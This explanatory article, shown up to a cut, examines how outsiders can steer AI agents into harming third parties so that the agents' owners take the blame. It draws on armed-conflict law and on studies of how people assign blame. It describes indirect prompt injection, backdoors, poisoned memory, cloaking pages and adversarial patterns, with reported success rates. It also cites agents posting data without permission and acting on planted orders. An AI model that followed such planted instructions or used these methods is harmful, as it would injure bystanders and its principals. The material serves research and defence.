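# Manipulating AI agents into harmful acts that are blamed on their principals

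## AI agents, their principals and the law of armed conflict

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, accounts or machinery, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. An agent works for a principal, which may be a person, a firm or a state. It decides what to do based on what it sees, reads and remembers, so an outsider who can shape those things can sometimes steer it into harming somebody, and the harm then looks like the principal's doing. It is hard to say who should be held responsible for that harm. People have had to consider this question in the law of war, because armies have long tried to fool each other's weapons, and civilians sometimes die when the deception works.

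### Agents and the parties around them

By the end of 2026, AI agents do a good deal of ordinary office work. They write and run software, search the web, answer email, place orders and make payments, and they can work on one task for hours without a person approving each step. Armed forces also have agents, such as drones and perimeter guns that use image recognition to pick out targets. A system that only advises an officer on what to strike does not meet the definition of an agent, because the officer decides, but an outsider can tamper with its advice too.

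The developer is the party that built the model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it into use. The deployer is usually the principal, but the separate term is useful for questions about deployment, such as how well the deployer tested the system, where it was running and who was monitoring it. A manipulator is anyone who shapes the agent's surroundings to change what it does. A third-party victim is anyone harmed who is neither the manipulator nor the principal.

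*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a post by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes an invented case that involves nearly all of these parties. A state called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns. The guns, which had never before misidentified a villager as a soldier, shoot dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. The only link between the dead is a turtle figurine that a vendor had been handing out that morning. The press condemns Alpha, which withdraws the guns. Weeks later, Alpha's investigators work out that its enemy, Beta, had printed the turtles with a shell pattern that made the guns classify them as rifles, and had smuggled them into the town. Alpha is the principal and deployer, Beta is the manipulator, and the villagers are the third-party victims, while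 the developer does not appear in the case.

The turtle is real. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) recounts how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed one in 2017 and showed photographs of it to Google's image classifier, which labelled it a rifle with around 90% certainty, even after they rotated and flipped it. This laboratory result from one classifier does not establish that any gun now in service would make the same error. Still, Kwik judged in 2024 that existing technology already made the massacre possible.

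The same parties appear in peacetime cases. Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent that reads its email and manages its orders. A rival sends a message written to make the agent cancel every order with one small farm, and the farm loses its income for the season. The wholesaler is the principal and deployer, the rival is the manipulator, and the farm is the victim. The farm will hold the wholesaler responsible first, because the wholesaler's name is on the cancellations.

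(Kwik's word for the manipulator is "adversary". The law of war uses that word for the enemy on the receiving end of a deception, so the two are easy to mix up.)

### Why an agent acts on its surroundings

An AI agent is useful because it can respond to circumstances its principal did not foresee. To do this, it has to take in information, for example through an inbox or a camera, and some of that material will have been produced by strangers. An agent that works with text reads web pages, messages and documents, and often cannot reliably tell who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

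Systems that learn from examples are more deeply vulnerable. Kwik points out that every countermeasure exploits something the target depends on. A smokescreen works because a laser-guided bomb needs a clear line of sight, and jamming works because a drone needs its radio link. Modern AI depends on data. To train a system to recognize tanks, developers give it hundreds of pictures of tanks rather than a written description, and it learns whatever patterns set those pictures apart.

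So a fault in the pictures becomes a fault in the system, and developers often cannot vouch for the pictures. Labelled photographs of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce, so developers short of material borrow open datasets without checking where they came from, pay outsiders to label data, or adapt a model that somebody else trained. Each of these shortcuts gives outsiders a chance to tamper with the data or the model. Armed forces take them too. Kwik cites press reporting that the Pentagon used gig-economy workers to label data for a drone project.

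A system may also learn patterns that no human would use. A commander knows that a human lookout is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, and can allow for that. An image-recognition model might work in a blizzard but fail because of a bumper sticker, which the commander has no reason to worry about. A deployer can therefore test a system in good faith, find it reliable and deploy it without discovering the flaw. An outsider who knows about the flaw can then trigger it without breaking into the system.

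When that happens, anyone looking at the damage finds the principal first, because the email came from the principal's address, the payment left its account under valid credentials, or the drone had its flag on the tail. In the turtle story, the press blamed Alpha immediately, but Alpha's own investigators took weeks to find Beta.

### When the law of armed conflict applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how states and armed groups may fight. A separate body of law covers who was right to start the fighting. The core of IHL is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified. States have entrusted the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva, with promoting understanding of these rules.

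The ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) treats the existence of a conflict as a matter of fact. Two states are in an armed conflict once one of them resorts to armed force against the other, whatever either government calls it. A minor skirmish can be enough, and the attacked state need not shoot back. Fighting that involves armed groups has to reach a higher intensity before the rules for civil wars apply. No central authority classifies these situations, so the parties have to do it themselves, and the ICRC also makes its own assessment.

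Private persons acting on their own cannot start a conflict between states, and neither can a mistake. The exception for mistakes could matter a lot for AI agents. If Beta tricked one of Alpha's drones into bombing a neutral state, Gamma, then Alpha could argue, on the ICRC's reasoning, that it never meant to hit Gamma and so the strike did not start a conflict between them. Gamma might not believe this, since the wreckage would show that the drone was Alpha's.

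According to the ICRC, experts generally accept that a cyber operation can start an armed conflict if its physical effects resemble those of ordinary weapons. The law is unsettled for operations that only disrupt or disable digital infrastructure. It is therefore unclear whether an armed conflict would begin if a manipulator tricked an AI agent into shutting down another state's tax system.

### Additional Protocol I

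Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains most of the rules that bear on manipulated agents. The ICRC's *Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* explains that the 1949 Conventions had left gaps on how combatants must behave and on how to protect civilians from the fighting. The Protocol supplements those Conventions and came into force in December 1978. It governs conflicts between states, and also wars of national liberation, in which a people fights colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime. It does not cover other civil wars.

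About 175 states are parties to the Protocol, but some militarily important ones are not. The United States signed in 1977, then spent years arguing over the text, internally and with its allies. It was particularly worried that the Protocol might give some non-state groups the privileges of regular soldiers, according to the ILA American Branch (2016), the US arm of an international association of lawyers. The United States decided in 1986 not to ratify, and President Reagan confirmed this publicly the next year. Israel is a party to the 1949 Conventions but not to the Protocol, according to the Geneva Academy's *Rule of Law in Armed Conflict Project RULAC*.

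Lawyers widely regard the Protocol's core duties as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty, though not necessarily in the Protocol's exact words. An argument that depends on the wording of one article is therefore stronger against France, which has joined, than against the United States, which has not.

### Attacks and the duties that come with them

Many of the rules protecting civilians apply only to operations that count as "attacks", according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), as published by the ICRC, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...", so a defender who returns fire is also attacking in the legal sense. The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of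 Armed Conflict* warns against relying on that sentence alone, since other parts of the law also bear on the word's meaning.

A computer command is only a string of characters, which makes it hard to recognise as violence. Kwik reports that lawyers have come to look at effects instead, so an act that is harmless in itself can be an attack if it results in death, injury or damage. One disputed point is whether handing out turtles can be an attack. Anyone who launches an attack has three duties.

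The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. For example, a sentry gun may fire on an enemy soldier carrying a rifle, but not on a villager carrying a figurine.

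The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful military target if the attacker can expect incidental harm to civilians that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For example, a commander may not bring down a block of flats full of families to kill one sniper on the roof. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so it is hard to apply when someone has secretly altered an AI system and its deployer expected it to behave differently.

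The principle of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and stop if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. For example, a drone crew must call off a strike if it discovers that the truck it is targeting is an ambulance. When planners must check an AI model whose errors nobody can list in advance, their duty depends heavily on how "feasible" is interpreted.

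A party that is not attacking still has duties, though weaker ones. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of those operations, as far as feasible. Kwik notes, however, that a party whose act falls short of an attack does not have to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. This makes it very important which side the law regards as the attacker.

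A breach by one side also does not excuse a breach by the other. This rule is explicit in Article 51 for the protection of civilians. If Alpha had tested its guns carelessly, it could not avoid blame by pointing to Beta's turtles.

### Why look to the law of war

Deception is an ordinary part of fighting, and states would not have accepted a law that banned it outright. Armies have used smoke against laser-guided munitions, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras and jammers against radar, and Kwik considers such countermeasures generally lawful. The Protocol permits ruses like these but forbids perfidy, which roughly means exploiting an enemy's trust in a legal protection, for instance by faking a surrender. IHL therefore has a well-developed distinction between lawful and unlawful deception, which few other bodies of law have had to draw under such pressure.

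The law of armed conflict has also had to deal with tricks that harm bystanders. In the Second World War, by Kwik's account, Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted the bombs to miss their military targets, not to destroy English homes. The case closely resembles the manipulation of an AI agent, with a pattern on a banner in place of the false reports and an image classifier in place of the German bomb-aimers.

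But IHL binds the parties to armed conflicts. A few of its rules, such as bans on stockpiling certain weapons, also apply in peacetime, but those bind states and don't apply to a wholesaler and a farm. Contract, negligence and criminal law govern outside war, where IHL can serve only as an analogy.

The analogy is weakest at its starting point, that deception is permitted by default. Enemies in war may lawfully try to kill each other's soldiers, so it would be odd to forbid them to lie to each other. Competing firms have no such licence to injure one another, so the rival that fooled the wholesaler's agent could not defend itself by saying that an army would have been allowed to do the same.

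## What it means to frame a principal through its agent

Framing a principal through its agent means causing the agent to harm a third party so that the principal gets the blame. Framing somebody ordinarily involves planting evidence, such as a bloody knife in an innocent man's car. When the framing is done through an agent, most of the evidence is genuine, because the principal's gun really fired or its account placed the order, and its own logs record it.

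Framing in this sense has five elements:

1. A manipulator shapes the agent's surroundings.
2. The agent does the harm.
3. A third party suffers the harm.
4. Observers attribute the harm to the principal.
5. The manipulator intends that attribution or profits from it.

### The turret and the purchasing agent

In another version of Kwik's massacre scenario, the enemy hands out patterned bags instead of turtles at a village market. An army has an automated turret on its perimeter, and everyone in the village knows the turret belongs to that army. The pattern fools the turret, which briefly opens fire on the villagers carrying the bags.

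The other example is commercial and involves the wholesaler again. Somebody sends its agent a document that looks like a routine update to delivery terms. The document contains instructions to order a truckload of cheese on credit from a small dairy, have it delivered to a warehouse that the wholesaler doesn't own, and assure the dairy that payment is on its way. The dairy never gets its money, but it has emails from the wholesaler's real address, so it reports the wholesaler for fraud.

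Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working, and the agent treats them as orders. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a close precedent. OpenAI had trained an AI model to look for weaknesses in its browser agent, and the model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. This was a demonstration, which OpenAI used to strengthen the agent. It harmed the user rather than an outsider, but it showed that a single planted email could make an agent send a false statement in its principal's name.

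### Taking the elements away

Agents also do damage when nobody has tampered with anything. According to *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026), an agent at Meta posted to an internal forum without permission in March 2026 and exposed operational data for two hours. In such a case the principal may have been careless or unlucky, but nobody has framed it. The agent's conduct alone may not show whether someone manipulated it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) deals with agents that wreck correct work after being falsely accused of a mistake. The accusation can come from a hostile outsider, a misleading environment or the agent's own invented history, and the agent cannot observe anyone's intent.

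A hacker who took over the turret by remote control would cause the same deaths and the same headlines, so a principal can take the blame for a hijacked machine too. Kwik finds that case legally simple because the weapon has a new operator, much as a stolen rifle does. The manipulator with the bags never touches the turret and has far less control over it. Text-based manipulation is similar, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that someone who plants content cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. Manipulation through the surroundings deserves its own category because this partial control makes responsibility so hard to assign.

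A fraudster could also get the cheese without using the agent, by forging the wholesaler's letterhead or cloning its buyer's voice. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked mock jurors about a fake kidnapping that worked because a woman's voice could be cloned from her TikTok videos. If the wholesaler is impersonated, it has the good defence that the message did not come from its systems. It doesn't have that defence when its own agent sent the message from its own account. Framing therefore requires the agent to take part in the harm.

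Framing differs from injections that rob the agent's own user because it requires a third-party victim. In OpenAI's standard example of an injection, an attacker's email tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) counts three parties in a typical case: the user, the agent and the outside source that the agent consults. Framing adds a fourth, the victim. Research has concentrated on harm to the user. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition whose 41 scenarios all involve actions that the user would clearly not want, such as hiding an email about a critical deadline. An agent that does well in these scenarios might still be easy to manipulate into harming a third party.

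The two kinds of harm can overlap. Zhang and Jiang define "owner-harm" as an outcome that an agent helped cause and that leaves its deployer worse off. Being framed usually does leave a deployer worse off. In one test task they discuss, planted text makes an agent send a phishing message, which they classify as damage to the deployer's reputation. Anyone who falls for the message is also a victim, so this is framing on a small scale. If the dairy had planted the document itself to sue the wholesaler, it could not count as a third-party victim, and the case would be closer to insurance fraud.

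A principal has not been framed if nobody attributes the harm to it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the target of a romance scam run by an agent sees only an invented persona and has no direct way to trace it to an operator. Similarly, if the dairy did not know whose agent placed the order, it would lose just as much cheese, but the wholesaler's reputation would not suffer. The same paper covers criminals who deliberately use their own agents to do harm, in which case blaming the principal is correct. A guilty person may deny responsibility, and *I-HITL* (2026) allows for the possibility that a human abuses an online service and later blames an AI agent for the damage.

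Observers of a framing are partly right. The turret did belong to the army, but they wrongly conclude that the army wanted to kill villagers or did not care whether it did. If the army had tested the turret badly, it would deserve some of the blame, and the manipulator would have framed it only for the rest. The observers' mistake can have consequences even if it is soon corrected. Alpha had already withdrawn its guns when it learned about the turtles.

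The manipulator's purpose is the most debatable element. Suppose a thief planted the document because he wanted the cheese. He has nothing against the wholesaler, but he benefits from the blame because the police will investigate the wholesaler before they look for him. A rival might throw the cheese away and care only about the scandal. Both have framed the wholesaler. A prankster who fooled the agent to see if it could be done, and confessed the next morning, would not have intended the blame or gained from it. His prank might well be a crime, but "framing" seems the wrong word for it. His confession leaves the dairy no better off, so an argument about compensating victims should probably not depend on the manipulator's purpose, which matters more for judging the manipulator.

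### What the manipulator wants

Kwik sorts the possible aims of a manipulator in war by the error the manipulator wants the system to make. He describes three strategies that use false positives, in which the system treats something as a target when it should not.

In a military false positive, the manipulator makes the system attack the deployer's own forces. The manipulator might cause the system to classify the deployer's tanks as enemy tanks, or distort what a human supervisor sees so that he approves a strike on his own base. This is sabotage rather than framing, because the principal is the victim. The case would be different if the tanks belonged to an ally, because the ally is a third party and might not believe that the shooting was a mistake.

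In a civilian false positive, the attacker wants, or at least welcomes, violence against civilians. Such attacks, including the one with the patterned bags, are the clearest case of framing. Kwik notes that armies have long tried to break their enemies' morale by killing civilians, and suggests that the psychological effect may be stronger if the defenders' own weapons kill them.

With an agnostic false positive, the manipulator only wants the system to waste its shots and does not care whether it hits a bus or a tree. Kwik's historical example is the false reports that Britain fed to Germany. If the system hits a bus, the manipulator has harmed third parties without planning to blame anyone. The diversion can turn into framing soon afterwards if the manipulator starts to exploit the blame, for instance by circulating photographs of the wreck.

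False negatives instead make the system overlook a real target. Soldiers might wear a fabric that hides them from its cameras, or sunglasses that it has learned to associate with civilians. A manipulator could also make the system detect dozens of imaginary civilians around a target, so that it calls off its strike. The agent harms nobody in these cases, so there is no harm to blame on its principal. Office agents are a partial exception, because they can do harm by staying silent. A planted message could ruin the dairy by making the wholesaler's agent hide the dairy's unpaid invoices, even if the agent never said anything false.

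The remaining strategy, which Kwik calls random drop, is a general loss of accuracy. Any error will do. This is easier to achieve than a chosen error, but the manipulator has little say in what happens, and the turret may just shoot at a field. It amounts to framing only if the errors hurt bystanders and the manipulator was counting on the outcry or makes use of it. (The legal status of each strategy is a separate matter, and depends largely on what the manipulator could foresee.)

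Kwik argues that an enemy might make a turret shoot villagers because the backlash could weaken the army that owns it, even though the deaths themselves would not. That could make a chosen error worth the extra difficulty of producing it. The army might have to retire a whole fleet of systems that otherwise work well to quiet its critics, and in a counter-insurgency it could quickly lose the support of the local population. All the systems in a fleet are likely to run on the same model, so people who have seen one turret fail have reason to distrust the others. A small technical team with a printer could therefore hold back a superpower whose weapons cost millions.

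Some of this damage would remain even after the truth came out. An army that could prove the bags caused the shooting would no longer look like a murderer of villagers. But it would also have shown that anyone who can print the right pattern can make its guns fire on a market, and few villages would want the guns back. In business, too, the damage to a principal's reputation can far exceed the direct loss. Losing a truckload of cheese is a modest loss for a wholesaler, but if its suppliers believe it cheats them, it can no longer buy on credit and may not survive.

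### Whom people blame

All of this assumes that people blame the principal when its agent does harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on how people assign blame between humans and AI systems. They recruited about 690 people in the United Kingdom and the United States through the research recruitment site Prolific, with 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others. In most versions, participants read that a powerful AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

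Carro and Lagnado varied who had decided what. The table gives the average blame ratings from their first four studies.

| What participants read | Human user | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (study 1) | 45 | 78 | – |
| User orders the hack (study 2) | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (study 2) | 50 | 74 | – |
| User mentions his plans, AI decides to seek money and to hack (study 2) | 49 | 73 | – |
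| AI orders the hack, human carries it out (study 3) | 87 | 57 | – |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack (study 3) | 94 | 26 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from its own tests (study 4) | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer had not tested properly (study 4) | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Ratings of causation followed a similar pattern. When Brown ordered the crime, participants held him mainly responsible, even though the AI system carried it out. When he asked only for money, they put more blame on the AI system but still blamed him too. Even when he had only told the system that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and it decided everything else by itself, his average rating was 49 out of 100. Ratings in this last case varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, as many participants blamed him heavily and many hardly at all.

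Participants blamed Brown less when there were more parties to blame. His blame rating fell from 50 to 36 when the story added a negligent developer, although in the new story Brown also went out for groceries and left the AI system unsupervised. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating was then 28 in the version where he had only asked for money.

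None of these stories includes a hidden manipulator, so the experiments cannot settle how people would treat a framed principal. Participants also knew exactly what Brown had asked for, whereas the dairy does not know what the wholesaler asked its agent to do and will probably assume that the wholesaler ordered the fraud. The closest figure is therefore the 87 for Brown when he ordered the hack, compared with about 50 for a user whose AI system chose the crime on its own. The difference of about 37 points is only a very rough indication of what a manipulator gains by staying hidden, because the stories in which Brown ordered the hack also described him as malicious.

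Another gap is that Brown was one man using a widely available AI system, whereas the principals most worth framing are firms and armies. Being a company would probably not protect the wholesaler. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared a human, a company and a robot, and found that people blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot less than either when harm resulted. Lack of control may not excuse a principal much either. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, participants judged three people who had not been driving when their cars injured a pedestrian in identical accidents: an owner in his own driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants held the people in the driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi.

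Exposing the manipulator should reduce the blame on the principal, judging by experiments on humans who do wrong under someone else's influence. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw found that people blame the wrongdoer less if a third party intended the act, because they see the third party as having been in control. The effect appeared only when the act matched the third party's intention precisely. An army might therefore be blamed less if its enemy designed the bags to make the turret shoot villagers than if the enemy wanted the turret to shoot at anything at all. This is an extrapolation, though, because the enemy manipulated the army's turret, not its soldiers.

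Some people will blame the AI system itself, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did, but it cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 mock jurors in the United States divide the fault for accidents involving AI, and about 36% of them gave some of it to the AI system. They then had to divide the fault again without the AI system. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed it, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both instead of to the company behind it. This was partly because jurors raised everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of the judgments the user or the victim received more than a proportional increase. One juror, asked about a leaked manuscript, had given the AI system 15%. Without it, the juror raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and cut the company's from 40% to 30%. The wholesaler is roughly in the user's position, so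 it could receive blame that people had first put on its agent. So could the dairy, because it shipped the cheese before being paid.

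## How an agent's surroundings can be made to produce harm

A manipulator who wants to frame a principal must first get the principal's agent to do something harmful. Researchers have found several ways to do this without breaking into the agent or stealing a password. In most of them, the manipulator only has to leave something where the agent will come across it, such as a pattern on a bag, a comment on a web page or a complaint that seems to come from a colleague.

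These methods differ in how much access they require, how well the manipulator can choose the victim, how long the harm takes to occur and what evidence they leave. These differences affect who is blamed. If a trick takes months to work, for example, the principal is unlikely to connect the harm to anything a stranger did.

### Six ways to steer an agent

An adversarial input is an object, image, signal or text that makes a model misread what is in front of it. Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or the memory an agent relies on. A backdoor is a response, planted by poisoning, that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in material the agent reads. Planted text can also give an agent a false memory that changes what it does weeks later. An agent that has done a job correctly may undo it if somebody wrongly tells it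 that the job caused a problem.

| Route | What the manipulator needs | Choice of victim | Time before the harm | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | A way to put an object or image in front of the agent | Whoever carries the object or stands near it | Seconds after the agent sees it | The object, and any sensor recordings |
| Poisoned training data | A way to slip examples into data that a developer uses | Poor | Months or years | The altered examples, if the developer kept them |
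| Backdoor | The same, plus a way to show the trigger later | Good | Months of dormancy, then seconds | A hidden response in the model, and the trigger |
| Indirect prompt injection | A way to send or post text that the agent will read | Good, because the text can name the victim | Minutes | The text, unless the manipulator removes or disguises it |
| Poisoned memory | One document that the agent processes | Fair, because the harm has to wait for a related task | Days to months | A note in the agent's memory, perhaps without its source |
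| False accusation | A message to the agent or a line in its project files | Mostly people who depend on the agent's work | Minutes | Something that looks like an honest complaint |

### From a misread turtle to pictures that give orders

The 2017 turtle experiment produced only a wrong label, because Google's classifier could not take actions. Developers have since built general-purpose models that interpret images and act on the results, so a misreading can cause harm without any human involvement.

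*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023), who hid instructions in slight changes to pictures and sound recordings. When a user asked an innocent question about a picture, the model followed the hidden instruction, although a person would hardly have noticed the change. In a cruder attack, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed phone-operating agents fake notifications that looked like part of the operating system. The attack succeeded in up to 93% of attempts in an Android test environment.

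A sentry gun that only sorts people into targets and non-targets cannot follow a written order, so the turtle is still the right comparison. A printed pattern makes the gun treat anyone carrying it as a target, but the manipulator can roughly choose the victims by choosing where to hand it out.

Attacking an agent with text takes less effort than attacking it with images. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) left image attacks out of its tests, partly because no method existed for producing adversarial images in large numbers.

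### Poisoned training data and backdoors

A manipulator can tamper with training data long before anyone deploys the agent. The shortcuts Kwik describes, such as borrowed datasets and outsourced labelling, make this possible. If the tampering only makes the model less accurate, the manipulator cannot predict whom it will hurt. With a backdoor, the manipulator has far more control because they choose when and where to present the trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, so the deployer's tests find nothing wrong.

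Franklin and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2024) and Tong and colleagues (2024), who split a backdoor's trigger into pieces and scattered them through a prompt or a conversation. The backdoor activated only when every piece was present, so it seldom activated by accident. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that deceptive behaviour in language models can persist through safety training, so later safety training may not remove a backdoor.

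A manipulator does not always need access to an agent's training. Many agents look things up in a store of documents, such as a company's internal wiki, or in records of their own past work. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted entries in these sources so that an agent would retrieve them when a query contained a trigger. According to Franklin and colleagues, this worked more than 80% of the time and left the agents' ordinary behaviour largely unchanged.

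Investigators have a reasonable chance of finding a bad entry in a wiki, especially if the wiki keeps an edit history. They are much less likely to find a backdoor inside a model, because someone who doesn't know the trigger has no particular reason to try it.

### Instructions in what the agent reads

A language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as one sequence of word fragments. A developer can mark some of the text as untrustworthy, but the model may act on it anyway. This is why indirect prompt injection works, and why the manipulator may need only an account on a website. *It's a TRAP!* tested browsing agents on copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services because users can edit much of what appears there, including reviews, comments and profiles.

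Checking who wrote something does not reliably solve the problem. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examined three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, as they read public discussions of software faults on GitHub. The agents generally refused to run commands suggested by strangers but would accept a fix from the project's maintainer. A stranger could get around this by posting a comment that confused the agent about who had written what. The agent then ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer. If the agent also kept notes, it might record the maintainer as the source of the command, and the maintainer would be wrongly blamed too.

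Planted text can manipulate even agents that are looking for security problems. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published an attack on people who use AI agents to check unfamiliar software for vulnerabilities. They scattered instructions through the source code of a software library. When a user asked the agent to assess the library, the agent ran the attackers' code on the user's machine. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, this worked on Claude Code with three different Claude models and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The attack required each product's automatic mode, but no plugins or other settings.

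The user was the victim in this demonstration, but a manipulator who can run code on a firm's computer could use it to attack someone else, and the attack would come from the firm's network. The manipulator would then be operating the machine, which is closer to the case of the hijacked turret than to that of the turret that misread a bag.

AI Now Institute concludes that organisations should not use such agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. This conclusion depends mostly on the claim that models inherently cannot tell instructions from data, because a single proof of concept shows that an attack can work but not how often. Planted text succeeds far more often against some models than others, which suggests that training and product design help. But a manipulator who can post a hundred comments may need only one to work.

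An attack can also depend on the deployer's choices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how a malicious ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, made the AI code editor Cursor leak sensitive information. The attack worked only if a developer had turned off human approval of the agent's actions. A principal that had done this could still be framed, but would find it harder to claim it had been careful.

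Success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Franklin and colleagues collect several:

- Verma and Yadav (2025) hid instructions in the code of 280 web pages and altered models' summaries of them in 15–29% of cases.
- Evtimov and colleagues (2025) partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios with simple injections, but the agents finished the attacker's task much less often.
- Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) got agents in simulated banking tasks to email personal data to an attacker about 20% of the time.

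For framing, the rate of finished tasks is the relevant one, since a half-written order for cheese does the dairy no harm.

A website can hide planted text from people who later go back to look for it. Franklin and colleagues describe a technique called cloaking, in which a website detects that its visitor is an AI agent and gives it a different version of the page. The two versions look identical to a human. If the wholesaler's staff visited the page afterwards, they would find nothing unusual, and their only proof would be whatever copy the agent had saved.

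### Traps that contain no instructions

Franklin and colleagues use the word "trap" for online content that someone has built to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They distinguish six types by what each one targets:

1. Content injection traps target perception, by hiding commands where a machine reads them and a person doesn't look.
2. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, through slanted or authoritative wording.
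3. Cognitive state traps target memory and learning.
4. Behavioural control traps target action, for instance by ordering the agent to send private data to an outsider.
5. Systemic traps target the way many agents react to one another.
6. Human-in-the-loop traps target the person who supervises the agent.

Semantic manipulation could be useful for framing a principal because it can leave little evidence. In a study the survey cites, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries. The agents picked less nutritious baskets, though nothing in the stories told them to. A rival could publish a few articles that describe the small dairy as unreliable, and the wholesaler's agent might stop ordering from it. An investigator who found the articles would have trouble telling them apart from honest criticism.

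Systemic traps seem much less suitable for getting a particular principal blamed. In one of the survey's examples, a fabricated financial report sets off a wave of selling by trading agents. The losses could be enormous, but many firms' agents would cause them together, so no single firm would stand out as the culprit.

Human-in-the-loop traps could make attempts to frame a principal more convincing. An agent might give a tired manager a misleading summary of the cheese order, and the manager might approve the order. The wholesaler could then no longer say that the agent had acted alone, because its own employee had approved the fraud.

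The evidence is uneven across the six types. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the survey itself calls systemic and human-in-the-loop traps a more theoretical threat.

### False memories

Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if a stranger gets a false note into that memory. They assumed that the stranger could only plant text in a document that the user asked the assistant to process, and could not see or edit the memory or take part in any later conversation.

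The attack works only if the assistant stores the false note, retrieves it in a later conversation and then acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the first step, storage, on 700 pairs, each consisting of a false note and a realistic document such as a news article, legal filing or piece of computer code. The note was meant to change the assistant's actions in 200 of the pairs, and its conversation, beliefs or preferences in the rest. They used one template for all the planted text, which a language model had improved by trial and error.

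The six models differed most at the first step, storing the notes. When they managed their own memory, GPT-5.4 stored 97% of the notes about actions, GPT-5.5 91.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5%, often because it explicitly refused. The product around the model also affected storage, as GPT-5.5 stored fewer notes in a setup that imitated Claude's or Gemini's.

To test the later steps, the researchers placed successfully planted notes among harmless ones and gave the agents new tasks. On tasks related to the note, the agents acted on it in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. This range excludes failures at the storage step. With all three steps combined, the manipulator got the intended action in 3–66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

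So the manipulator can choose the kind of task in which the harm will occur but not the day, which may be enough to frame the principal. For example, a false note about the dairy would go unused until the wholesaler's agent next dealt with it.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. They planted the note in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results confirm that the problem exists in real products, but they are weak evidence of how common it is because the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded.

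A false memory is unusually misleading evidence because the assistant records it as a fact about its own user. One of the paper's examples is a note that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular outside address. Suppose the wholesaler's agent had stored a false note that its owner prefers not to pay small suppliers. An investigator who read it would see what looked like the owner's own instruction, so the note would count as evidence against the owner instead of revealing the manipulation.

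### False accusations against sound work

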